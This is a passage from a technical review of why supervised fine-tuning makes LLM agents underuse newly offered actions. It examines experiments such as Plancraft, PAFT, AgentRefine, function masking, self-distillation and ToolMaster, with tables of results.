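| No need to search | It finishes the command but gains little | Mostly for recipes it hasn't learned |

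More than one explanation may be true at once, and different models may have different problems.

### Does the model already know the recipe?

In Plancraft, lack of need explains little of why the fine-tuned model stopped choosing "search". The model failed 90 percent of the hard tasks even with the action available. It may have known the recipes for many of the tasks it solved, but it could hardly have known every recipe it needed for the ones it failed. Some failures could have come from misplacing ingredients despite knowing the recipe, but searching could have helped there too, because the result also gives the slots.

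Knowing recipes also can't explain why the model never used "impossible", because an agent that knows a recipe and can see that an ingredient is missing has a good reason to stop.

A weaker version of this explanation is more plausible. The expert was a program with every recipe in its code, so every example goes straight to the next correct move. A model trained on these examples can learn to go straight to a move without learning all the recipes needed to choose the right one. Comparing how often it searches for items from the training plans and for new items would help to test this. If it searched equally rarely for both, its searching would depend little on which recipes it has learned.

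The SFT model in Lv and colleagues' directory sandbox ignored the new shortcuts, and the better explanation is that it didn't need them, since its familiar route still worked. But the model also ignored a substitute for a tool that had stopped returning information, which a lack of need can't explain.

### What an inspection of trained planners found

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) examines the probabilities and internal activity of a fine-tuned model. The model is Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model, trained with LoRA on two planning domains, Blocksworld and a simplified version of Logistics in which airplanes carry packages between cities.

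The experiment compared three kinds of training plan. "Optimal" plans came from a standard planning program and went efficiently to a goal. Random walks took two to five steps, each chosen with equal probability from all the valid actions, and the endpoint of each walk served as its goal. The third kind were random walks that never returned to a situation they had already visited. The three sets for each domain were the same size. On new problems of the kind the models had trained on, between 97 and 100 percent of each model's plans reached the goal.

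Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action. Usually, more than 90 percent of these actions were invalid, such as picking up a block that had another on top of it. For each plan, they checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The table shows the share of plans that passed.

| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
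|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 9% | 4% |
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 33% |

The models trained on optimal plans put almost all of their probability on the action they were about to take and gave other valid actions a negligible share, much like the invalid ones. The gradient argument predicts this. An optimal plan contains one action for each situation, whereas random walks include all the valid ones about equally often, so training on random walks doesn't favor any one of them.

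Random walks without returns still involve a lot of exploration, but they leave out valid actions that lead back to an earlier situation. With these walks, the share of plans that passed fell by more than half. Emami and colleagues suggest that the missing actions explain the gap, though the two sets of walks may differ in other ways.

To see what the models still represented internally, they trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. The model's own weights stay fixed. For activations $h$, a linear probe calculates

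$$P(\text{valid}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Because a linear probe can do little computation of its own, a high score means that the information is present in the activations in a simple form. It doesn't mean that the model uses this information to choose its actions.

From the middle layers onward, the probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly, with F1 scores near 1.0 for all three kinds of training plan. The models trained on optimal plans therefore had information about which actions were valid, even though their output probabilities didn't reflect it.

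This result supports part of the claim that the ability stays intact. In the invented crafting example, training preserved the order of the unused actions, so "think" remained more probable than "search". But in these planners, valid alternatives didn't reliably rank above invalid ones, so sampling more randomly could produce many useless actions along with the useful ones.

The experiment also differs from Plancraft because every type of action, such as stacking a block, occurred in the training data, and only some uses of it were missing in certain situations. Emami and colleagues didn't run the ranking test on Gemma before fine-tuning, so training on optimal plans may have failed to teach a good ranking rather than destroyed one. They also didn't test whether the information found by the probes affects the model's choices.

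Training on ordinary random walks keeps many valid actions probable, but that evidently isn't enough to make a good planner. When the researchers moved from problems with three to five blocks to problems with six to ten, the models trained this way never reached the goal. With six blocks, the success rate was 59 percent for models trained on optimal plans and 53 percent for those trained on walks without returns.

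### Models that fail to call tools before any such training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, used probes to predict whether requests involving math, code, search and translation needed a tool. In three Qwen2.5 chat models, the probes had an AUC above 0.99, meaning that more than 99% of the time they gave a randomly chosen request that needed a tool a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. With shuffled labels, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the result of guessing.

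The models still often failed to call the tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model called one in only 11 percent of the cases that needed it. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 44 percent, but its rate varied widely by task. It almost always called a tool for translation, but only 21 percent of the time for search.

Wang and colleagues argue that much depends on the first few tokens, where the marker that opens a tool call competes with the start of an ordinary answer. They also tested whether the information in the activations could influence this competition. They computed the average difference between activations for requests that needed a tool and those that didn't, then added it to the smaller Qwen model's activations. The probability of a tool call rose by about 5.5 percentage points. Subtracting it lowered the probability by about as much, and a random change had almost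 no effect. (They turned this into a remedy, which works only for models that can already call tools.)

However, Wang and colleagues used ordinary chat models that they hadn't fine-tuned on trajectories. The results show that a model can fail to call a tool despite having information about the need for one. They don't show that training on expert plans causes this failure.

The near-perfect AUC may also be partly due to easy examples. In *ASA*, each request either clearly needs a tool or clearly doesn't, but in practice, whether a tool is needed depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked each model every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model gave at least one wrong answer. By this standard, probes still worked fairly well for arithmetic, where a long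 expression looks difficult, but generally less well for factual questions.

One of their four models was Llama 3.1 8B, which Dagan and colleagues fine-tuned. Without training on expert plans, it called a calculator for only 26 percent of the arithmetic problems that required one by this definition, and a search tool for 43 percent of the factual questions. In the two models whose errors Cheng and colleagues traced in detail, the probe had usually predicted correctly whether a tool was needed, but the model did not act accordingly. Plancraft's untuned Llama did search regularly, though, so this tendency to leave needed tools unused can't explain the drop after fine-tuning.

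Untuned models can also have the opposite problem of calling tools they don't need. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six Qwen and Llama models on tasks of clearly different difficulty. The models averaged more than one tool call per task, and many of these calls were for tasks they could have solved directly. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Probes could again predict the need for a tool, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.96.

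Sun and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent when they told it to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. It often wrote that it would call a tool but then didn't produce a valid call. This happened without any fine-tuning, so even a complete failure to call tools is weak evidence that a model has lost the ability.

Their remedy resembles the test that nobody has reported for Plancraft. They begin the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" and let the model continue. When a probe chose between this sentence and its opposite, the models made 38 percent fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7 percent in accuracy. At least in untuned models, supplying a few words can change the decision about whether to use a tool, and the model can still carry out that decision.

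None of these groups ran the same probe before and after training a model on expert plans. If the probe predicted the need to search equally well both times but the model searched far less after training, that would be evidence that training lowered the probability of searching rather than causing general forgetting.

### Rescuing failed attempts by changing one step

A more direct way to test an agent's remaining abilities is to change one of its decisions and let it continue. Liu and colleagues tried this with Tongyi DeepResearch, the research agent that underused its three new visual tools. They took 100 failed attempts at visual search questions and 100 at text search questions, and had a stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, choose a step to rewrite in each.

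The stronger model chose the step with the whole failed attempt in its input. It then wrote a new thought and action using only the history up to that point, without the correct answer. The software executed the new action, and Tongyi continued from the result. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also let Tongyi continue from its original version of the step.

| Version of the step | Visual search | Text search |
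|---|---|---|
| Tongyi's original | 11% | 4% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 | 17% | 6% |

The comparison matters because some failed attempts succeed on a second try by luck. On visual search, rewriting one step fixed 12 more attempts in 100 with Gemini and 6 more with GPT-5. The improvement with Gemini is probably real. The other differences are small enough to be chance, although all four go in the same direction.

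Liu and colleagues interpret the rescues as a sign that Tongyi had abilities that were being suppressed. Tongyi did the rest of the work itself in the rescued attempts, so it must have been able to finish the task from the new position. This is hard to reconcile with a general loss of ability, at least in those cases.

But the rewritten step also helps directly, since it may contain a better search query, a better interpretation of the evidence or information that Tongyi wouldn't have found. The stronger model also knew how the attempt had failed when it chose the step. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that intervening at the step it chose rescued more attempts than intervening at a random step or at the first or last mistake, so part of the benefit comes from choosing the right step.

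The rewritten step did not have to use a new tool. In the failed search for a character in a green hood, Tongyi had already run an image search, and the rewritten step made better use of those results. Rewriting also seemed to help somewhat on text questions, where visual tools should matter little. The experiment therefore tests whether Tongyi can recover from a bad decision more than whether it avoids new tools.

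Supplying only the name of a new tool and letting Tongyi write the rest would isolate the effect better, as would having the stronger model rewrite the same step using only the original five tools. Even with Gemini's help, 77 percent of the visual attempts failed, and the experiment can't show how many of these failures came from a lack of ability.

### Which explanations survive

General forgetting alone explains Plancraft's result poorly, although it does happen, as Shemla and colleagues' multiple-choice test showed. The fine-tuned model may have become worse at using the recipes it found, but it rarely searched for any, and most of its few searches were apparently valid.

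The model appears to favor familiar actions over what its action list says, as long as those actions remain available. The idea that it ignores the list altogether also explains only part of the evidence. It fits the sandbox's SFT version, which kept using a familiar tool in ways that contradicted the tool's new description. But that version coped well when Lv and colleagues gave the tool a new name with the same meaning, so it must have been able to find a new action in the list when the old one was gone. In Plancraft, "move" and "smelt" are always available, so the model can keep choosing them.

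The best-supported explanation of why Plancraft's model so rarely searches is that SFT made searching less probable. This follows from how SFT works, provided the effect carries over to prompts with new actions, and it fits both the model's occasional valid searches and the inspection of Gemma's planners. It is less certain that the underlying ability is fully intact. Probes show only that some relevant information remains, and the rescue experiment used a different agent, which was trained with RL as well as SFT and received outside help.

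A low probability and a habit of favoring familiar actions may also be two descriptions of the same change. Developers could distinguish them by retraining the model with "search" in some of the plans and then offering it another new action. The model would try that action if it had learned to consult the list, but would ignore it if it had only learned to search.

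## Training data that keeps new actions in use

If a model rarely searches after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because no expert plan contains a search, developers can add searches to the plans. This should work for actions they know about in advance, but not for actions added later. Several groups have therefore kept SFT but changed the training examples more broadly, by renaming tools, inserting failures or inventing environments. They mostly tested their models on tools similar to those in the training data, and the few results for truly new actions are mixed.

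### Adding searches to an expert plan

In an invented example, the task is to make Plancraft's green bed from a cactus in inventory slot I5 and a white bed in I12. The planner would solve it with one smelt and three moves. The table shows how a developer could add two searches and a note to that plan.

| Action | Reply from the environment | In the planner's version |
|---|---|---|
| Search for green bed | Recipe: white bed and green dye, anywhere in the grid | No |
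| Think: "I have a white bed but no green dye" | Ok | No |
| Search for green dye | Recipe: smelt a cactus | No |
| Smelt the cactus from I5 into I20 | Green dye in I20 | Yes |
| Move the dye from I20 to A1 | Green dye in the grid | Yes |
| Move the white bed from I12 to A2 | Green bed in the output slot | Yes |
| Move the green bed to I6 | Task complete | Yes |

Developers could generate these steps automatically. The recipes used in the planner's solution are known, so a short program could insert the searches, run the new plan in the environment and record the real replies. A template or a stronger language model could supply the notes.

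If every plan looked like this one, the model would learn to search before every recipe, including those it already knows. It would be better to add a search only where the untuned model tends to get the recipe wrong. Even then, the plans would come to include more searches than the model needs, because they also teach it recipes as training goes on.

Training on such plans would teach the model to use "search" and "think", but not new actions in general. Both would then appear in the fine-tuning data, so they would no longer be new. The plans would still not include "impossible".

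Separating new tools from new functions helps in judging the broader methods. *ToolCompass* (2026) groups tools that do the same job, even in different applications, into "function classes". A renamed map tool is a new tool with a familiar function. Plancraft's "search" is a harder case because it looks something up, which neither of the planner's actions, move and smelt, does. A method that helps with the renamed map tool may do little for "search".

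### Altering 30 percent of the trajectories

After finding that SFT had made their directory agent rigid, Lv and colleagues tried to repair it with Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT). They kept the model and the training settings and changed only the data. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the original set of successful trajectories, $\mathcal{G}$ a procedure that alters them and $\alpha$ the share to alter, the new training set is

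$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D} \,\cup\, \alpha \cdot \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D})$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.3. If the training set stayed the same size, that means about 1,800 altered examples out of 6,050.

In some of the alterations, another language model rewords the tools' names and descriptions or adds noise to them, without changing what the tools do.

Other alterations insert unexpected feedback. For example, the agent may call the map tool and receive coordinates in the original trajectory. In the altered version, the reply might be that another tool has replaced the map tool. The agent then calls the replacement, receives the coordinates, and continues as before. Training on this corrective call gives the model practice in adjusting to unexpected feedback.

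The remaining alterations create dead ends. They replace a successful reply with a fatal error, offer no other tool and remove the rest of the trajectory. The expert's next action is to decline to answer.

Lv and colleagues tested the trained model on some of the hardest changes from their sandbox, including the price tool whose description forbids its old use, redirection to a substitute tool, and the reversed lookups. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy after 800 training steps for each version of the model, including those trained with only one kind of alteration.

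| Training data | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trajectories | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 |
| All three alterations | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 |
| Renaming only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 |
| Dead ends only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 |

Each alteration mainly reduces the failure it resembles. Unexpected feedback almost eliminates the loss from redirection but barely affects the loss on reversed lookups. Renaming helps most when the model must reread the tool descriptions. Dead ends do little for these three tests, though they largely fix the model's failure to refuse unsolvable tasks. All three alterations, however, reduce the loss in the forbidden-tool test.

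Altering 30 percent of the trajectories worked slightly better than altering 20 or 40 percent. The results for 30 and 40 percent never differed by more than 2.5 points, which is too small a difference to establish the best share.

It isn't obvious what these percentages are relative to. After 200 steps, the PAFT model's change in the forbidden-tool test was +28.6 percent, and forbidding one of a model's tools is unlikely to improve its score that much. The figure makes more sense if the baseline is the ordinary SFT model at the same step, which was still learning and answered only 66 percent of the questions correctly with unchanged tools. On that reading, the PAFT model scored about 84 percent in the forbidden-tool test after 200 steps and 79 percent after 800, when the ordinary SFT model scored 41 percent. Lv and colleagues don't give the PAFT model's accuracy with unchanged tools, so it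 is unclear whether the alterations made it less accurate on ordinary questions.

The forbidden-tool column is also the most reliable of the three, because the summary figures for the other two tests don't match the detailed results. PAFT's −9.8, listed under "reversed order", may actually be the result for the move to a medical setting.

None of these tests involved an action with a new function. In the forbidden-tool test, the correct tool does the same thing as the old price tool under another name, and PAFT's training data contains many renamed tools. Lv and colleagues also mention redirection to another tool as an example of the feedback they insert. They generated the alterations without using the test's specific variations, so the model hadn't seen the same names or messages, but it had practiced the same kinds of change.

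The PAFT paper does not report the method's results on the composite tools, the optional shortcuts that most resemble Plancraft's "search". We therefore know that PAFT helps a model switch tools when it has to, but not whether the model will try a new tool when the old ones still work.

### Keeping mistakes in the trajectory

Fu and colleagues trained the AgentRefine agent with refinement tuning, which replaces expert plans for one environment with trajectories from thousands of invented environments.

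GPT-4o starts from a short description of a person, such as their job and interests, and writes a script for a small text game. The script contains places, objects, a task and the available actions. Each action has a name, its allowed parameters and a pattern for checking commands. The script also includes some irrelevant places and objects to make mistakes more likely. Because each game has its own actions, the model being trained can't do well by memorizing one list.

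GPT-4o then acts as both the player and the game master, who describes what happens and marks errors. Software checks the result, and GPT-4o has to try again if the player doesn't finish the task or corrects fewer than two mistakes.

The mistakes remain in the trajectory, but the model doesn't train to reproduce them. In the notation used earlier for SFT, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[a_t \text{ is correct}]\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

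where $a_t$ includes the player's written reasoning as well as the action. A mistake adds nothing to the loss at its own step, but it stays in the history $h_t$ of every later step. The model therefore learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

This depends on labeling mistakes correctly. In a check of 100 steps, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 47 of the 50 steps it had labeled correct and 41 of the 50 it had labeled wrong. The loss therefore excludes some correct steps and includes a few wrong ones.

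Fu and colleagues trained several versions on 8,000 examples each to find out which parts of the method matter. The table shows success rates in percent. The last column averages BabyAI, SciWorld, PDDL and Jericho, weighted by number of tasks.

| Version | ALFWorld | PDDL | Four environments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.5 | 21.7 | 22 |
| Corrections in the data but not in the loss | 40.3 | 20.0 | 19 |
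| No mistakes or corrections in the data | 49.3 | 11.7 | 16 |
| Mistakes included in the loss | 29.9 | 8.3 | 12 |

When the training data contains no mistakes and corrections, success on PDDL falls from 21.7 to 11.7 percent, while ALFWorld hardly changes. The drop on PDDL is only six tasks out of 60, but BabyAI, SciWorld and Jericho decline as well, so the corrections probably help. Training on the mistakes themselves is worse than leaving them out. A developer who adds failed attempts to a dataset without excluding the errors from the loss could easily make the agent worse.

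AgentRefine handled reworded ALFWorld commands just as well without corrections in its training data. Averaged over the original wording and four changes to it, success was 48.5 percent with corrections and 48.8 percent without them. Success fell to 31.0 percent with only 4,000 examples, so the number of invented games, and perhaps their variety, seems to matter more than corrections for this kind of robustness.

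Where expert trajectories are available, the method can do worse than training on them. On ALFWorld, the final AgentRefine model solved a third fewer tasks than Agent-FLAN, which had trained there, when each model gave its most likely output. This is mainly because AgentRefine had no examples from the target environment, not because its training data included mistakes. When Fu and colleagues sampled outputs more randomly over ten runs, AgentRefine averaged 60.1 percent and Agent-FLAN 54.7 percent. A developer with a thousand expert plans would presumably want to combine them with invented games, but none of these versions tests that combination.

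Refinement tuning also looks less impressive with a larger model. With Llama 3 70B, AgentRefine solved 33 percent of the tasks in the four environments other than ALFWorld, compared with 20 percent for Agent-FLAN and 46 percent for the general Instruct model. A developer who needed an agent for unfamiliar environments would have done better to use the Instruct model without further tuning. This comparison doesn't measure forgetting, though, because AgentRefine probably started from the base model.

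These environments are a harder test of unfamiliar actions than PAFT's renamed tools. AgentRefine was not trained in any of them, though some of its invented games may have had similar actions. However, the environments don't include the old actions, so the agent can't fall back on them.

### Hiding the names of tools

PAFT rewords tool names, but the new names still give the model a hint. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) removes that hint with function masking. It replaces the names of functions and their parameters with random strings, using the same strings in the training prompts and the correct answers. It also randomizes the default values and writes them into the descriptions. A function for adding two numbers might appear as "q7_xk" with its description unchanged, so the model has to read the description to call the function correctly.

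Lin and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 public examples of function calls, the dataset also used for Salesforce's xLAM models. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way had an average F1 score of 74.9 on five benchmarks, compared with 67.7 for an xLAM model built on the same family. The score counts both the function and its arguments. Masking may not account for all of the gain, because they also added 7,500 examples in which no available function fits the request.

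In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of masking better by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model several times and masking a different share of the examples each time. More masking slowed the model's progress on the benchmark it was trained on but improved its results on another benchmark, API-Bank. Later work has used masking more sparingly. *ToolPRM* (2025) masks only some of the examples when training a model that guides another model's function calls. Average accuracy was slightly higher with masking (85.6 percent) than without it (84.9 percent).

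These benchmarks contain functions that the models hadn't trained on, but they mostly present a request and a list of functions, at least one of which matches the request. The model has to pick the right function from its description, and has no habit of choosing a familiar one instead.

Masking during SFT helped much less in an agent that works step by step. In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that can read images. In one experiment, they used SFT only on jigsaw puzzles, with either ordinary or random tool names, and then gave the model tools with new definitions but the same functions. On a different task, planning and checking routes on pictures of maps, the untuned model scored 28.1 percent, the version with ordinary names 29.4 and the version with random names 30.4. On jigsaws, random names lowered the score from 83.5 to 77.9.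 But the version with random names benefited much more from later RL, so masking may have taught it something that didn't show after SFT alone.

This fits the result of Belcamino and colleagues, whose planning model trained on meaningless action names and still failed in every new domain. Masking action names encourages a model to work out what an action does from its description, but the model also has to recognize when the action would be useful.

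### Mixing in other data

An older approach, used by AgentTuning in 2023 and Agent-FLAN in 2024, is to add ordinary conversations to the agent's training data. According to Fu and colleagues, both found that training on agent data alone made models worse at agent tasks outside the training environments.

Fu and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they added ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On MT-bench, which rates answers to general requests out of 10, Agent-FLAN rose from 3.73 to 5.71 and AgentRefine from 3.96 to 5.91. AgentRefine's success in unfamiliar environments also improved. Fu and colleagues treat ShareGPT as an addition to Agent-FLAN, so the version in their main comparison was apparently trained without general conversations and may look weaker than the one Agent-FLAN's developers trained.

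Mixing in conversations mostly counters general forgetting. The conversations contain no crafting tasks, so they don't directly train the model to search more often in Plancraft. They could help indirectly by preserving its tendency to follow whatever instructions are in the prompt. The ShareGPT results don't show whether this happens, because they come from new environments rather than a familiar one with an added action.

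More recent projects also mix in other kinds of agent task. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent on 33,000 trajectories, most of them about searching the web. Web questions rarely require the agent to run code, so they included a small amount of data from other tasks to preserve its ability to use tools such as code execution. Like adding searches to Plancraft's plans, this keeps an action in use by including it in the training data. The main results don't separate the effect of this mixture from that of the rest of the training.

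### A tool kept out of the training data

Song and colleagues also ran one of the few tests with an action completely absent from the SFT data. Their route-planning task has two parts, finding a safe path across a map with obstacles and checking whether a given path is safe. The absent action was A*, a program that calculates the shortest safe path. They offered it at test time alongside the familiar tools, much as Dagan and colleagues added "search" to Plancraft.

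The model trained only with SFT called A* an average of 0.49 times per question, about six times as often as Plancraft's fine-tuned model searched, and 85 percent of its A* calls worked. SFT on expert trajectories evidently doesn't always stop a model from trying a new action.

This could be because the training trajectories, unlike Plancraft's, used a variety of tools and included written reasoning before each call. It may also have mattered that the model often needed help, since it found the right path only 41 percent of the time without A*. But Song and colleagues don't report how often the untuned model called A*, so SFT may still have reduced its use of A*.

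With the new tool, A*, the overall score fell from 64.9 to 61.2 percent. Success at finding paths rose from 41.0 to 46.0 percent, but success at checking them fell from 93.6 to 79.4 percent because the model also called A* there, where it was only a distraction. The untuned model in Plancraft similarly used "impossible" where it didn't help.

Examples of backtracking and tool failure didn't solve this either. Song and colleagues compared two versions of the model trained with both SFT and RL but without A*. Only one had such examples in its SFT data. When they added A*, the version trained on these examples called it 0.68 times per question, but only 17 percent of its calls worked. The other version called it 0.52 times per question, and 94.5 percent of its calls worked. Training on failures may have made the model more likely to try the tool without making it any better at using it.

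Giving the model practice in trying out tools before it relies on them may help more. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) compares training that includes such trials with training on correct trajectories alone, and sorts the test tools by their similarity to familiar ones. The model trained only on correct trajectories tended to choose the most similar tools, even when the problem didn't require them. Adding trials helped most on problems that required unfamiliar tools. But even the least similar tools may share a function with something in the training data, so this is weaker evidence about truly new actions than the test with A*.

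## Training methods that keep new actions in use or restore them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the score of the expert's next action and lowers the scores of all the others, however varied the training examples are. Several groups have changed this objective or added a later stage in which the agent practices with unfamiliar tools. Most report better results with tools the model hadn't trained on. Few have tested a new tool that competes with a familiar one, as "search" does in Plancraft.

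### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher receives the task, an expert's solution and an instruction to write its own response, while the student receives only the task. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's probabilities for the same text. The student therefore practices on its own output, including its mistakes, and developers don't have to supply a score for the outcome.

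Let $x$ be the task, $c$ the expert's demonstration and $y$ the student's response, with $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher. The version that worked best in practice minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum covers every possible next token $v$ and measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.

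This changes the target for unused actions. The gradient on an action's score is still $p(a) - q(a)$, but $q(a)$ is now the teacher's probability for the action, not the share of examples in which the expert took it. Suppose the student's probability of searching is 0.10, and the teacher's is still 0.05 after it sees that the expert made a move. SFT would keep lowering the student's probability toward zero, whereas SDFT would stop at 0.05.

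However, a teacher with the solution in its prompt may not need to search. A Plancraft solution shows which item goes in which slot, so the teacher could give "search" almost no probability and train the student to do the same. SDFT should therefore help more with optional actions such as note-taking than with actions that only retrieve information already in the demonstration. This is a prediction, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not offer their models any new actions after training.

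The tool test, ToolAlpaca, gives the model a request and a description of some tools, and the model has to write the correct call. Qwen2.5-7B did this 42 percent of the time on its own and every time with the demonstration in its prompt, so the prompted model was a reliable teacher. The teacher also stayed closer to the untuned model than an SFT model did, at 0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In separate runs on tool calls, science questions and medical questions, SDFT gave higher accuracy on the new task than SFT. SDFT also caused no significant loss on a set of general benchmarks, while SFT caused a substantial loss.

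Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes long reasoning before it answers, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. This experiment is closer to what may have happened in Plancraft, whose plans also contain no written reasoning. SFT shortened the model's responses by 29 percent and cut its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. SDFT shortened responses by 9 percent and raised accuracy to 43.7 percent.

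SDFT takes about two and a half times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, which small models do less well. On science questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher with SDFT than with SFT and the seven-billion one scored four points higher, but the three-billion one scored lower. SDFT is therefore unsuitable for some of the models that developers most want to run on devices.

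### When there is no forgetting to prevent

Developers who use LoRA may see little general forgetting in the first place. EdwinS9 (2026), in *Qwen3-8B · SDFT Robot Skill Planner (LoRA adapter)*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 668 plans made from eight robot skills, such as "pick" and "open". The SDFT version planned successfully in about 61 percent of 132 new tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored about 71 percent before training and essentially the same after either SFT or SDFT. (This was a variant of SDFT, in which the teacher saw the solution to a similar task instead of the same one.)

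EdwinS9 attributes the stable MMLU score to LoRA, which trains only about 1 percent as many parameters as the model contains. But the models that Shemla and colleagues trained with a compressed form of LoRA still lost general knowledge. A stable MMLU score is also weak evidence about new actions, since a model could keep all its knowledge and still fail to use a newly added ninth skill.

### Self-distillation with live tools

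Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026), in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, adapted SDFT to agents that make many tool calls. Their model is large, with 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for each token. The company Writer built it from the open model GLM-5.2.

One method starts with a successful trajectory from a teacher model and reduces it to an outline. The outline keeps the reasoning steps and tool names in order but hides the arguments, numbers, dates and final answer. Guided by the outline, the student model gets up to six attempts at the task with real tools. A judge model compares the result with the teacher's answer, and a separate filter rejects attempts that copied the outline or answered without calling a tool.

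Hiding the answers partly solves the problem of a teacher that doesn't need to search, because the student has to look up every value itself. But the outline still lists the tools the teacher used, so it doesn't encourage the student to use any others.

The accepted attempts become training data for a modified form of SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{mean}\big(P \log p_\theta\big) + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

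Here $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token in the data, and $P$ is the same number treated as a fixed weight. The second term penalizes distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the original model. Du and colleagues calculate this penalty only on tokens in the training data, so it protects an unused action indirectly, by limiting how probable the expert's choice can become.

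The weight $P$ also shrinks the corrective gradient for actions that have already become rare. For an action with a probability of 0.001, the gradient falls from −0.999 to about −0.001. This objective suits a model that already uses its tools well, but it would be a poor way to restore an action that earlier training had suppressed.

Palmyra x6 beat Writer's previous default model on six benchmarks, by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that was a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Palmyra x6 scored 80.6 percent and GLM-5.2 itself scored 81.5 percent, which suggests that little general knowledge was lost. Du and colleagues also ran twelve trials with SFT and the modified version but give no scores, and they warn that the gains may not extend to toolsets very unlike those in training.

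### Trying a tool before relying on it

*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* addresses a problem much like the one in Plancraft. In its example, an agent needs a new joke-of-the-day tool but calls the familiar search tool, which returns nothing useful. The paper's method, ToolMaster, trains the agent to make trial calls first to see what each tool does.

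A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, writes the training examples. It tests tools with sample inputs, uses what it learns to solve the task, and corrects its errors. The small model is trained with SFT on examples from 1,500 queries, then with reinforcement learning (RL) on 800 more, where it earns one point for the correct format and one for a correct answer. The table gives success rates in percent. StableToolBench resembles the training data, while TMDB (a film database) and ToolHop (questions that need several tools in sequence) test the model on other tools.

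| Model | Training | StableToolBench | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 43.4 | 69.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT on successful runs | 53.8 | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToolMaster | 66.4 | 86.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 47.6 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT on successful runs | 59.1 | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | ToolMaster | 66.3 | 82.0 | 45.0 |

Ordinary SFT lowered both models' scores on TMDB. ToolMaster raised them above those of the untuned versions, by 17 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only three for Qwen3-8B. The trial calls account for only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B trained in the same two stages without trials scored 61.5 percent on StableToolBench, about five points below the full method.

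Trial calls take time, and some can't be undone, such as sending an email to test an email tool. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* recommends safeguards or an isolated copy of the environment for tools that change data.

### Steering trials toward the right kind of tool

An agent with a limited number of steps can also waste them on trials. *ToolCompass* tests this in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agents trained on 90 tasks that never needed the Amazon or Gmail apps, then were tested on 417 tasks that did. MatchTIR, one of the methods compared, rewards agents for matching a reference list of calls. Its agents made about a third fewer calls than those trained with ordinary RL, but their success rate on these tasks was lower (54.0 versus 56.8 percent).

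Useful exploratory actions often look like mistakes. In one AppWorld task, the agent tries to gift-wrap a product on Amazon and gets an error because the product isn't in the cart. It then adds the product and tries again. Training that penalizes the first attempt would discourage the agent from discovering that the product must be in the cart first.

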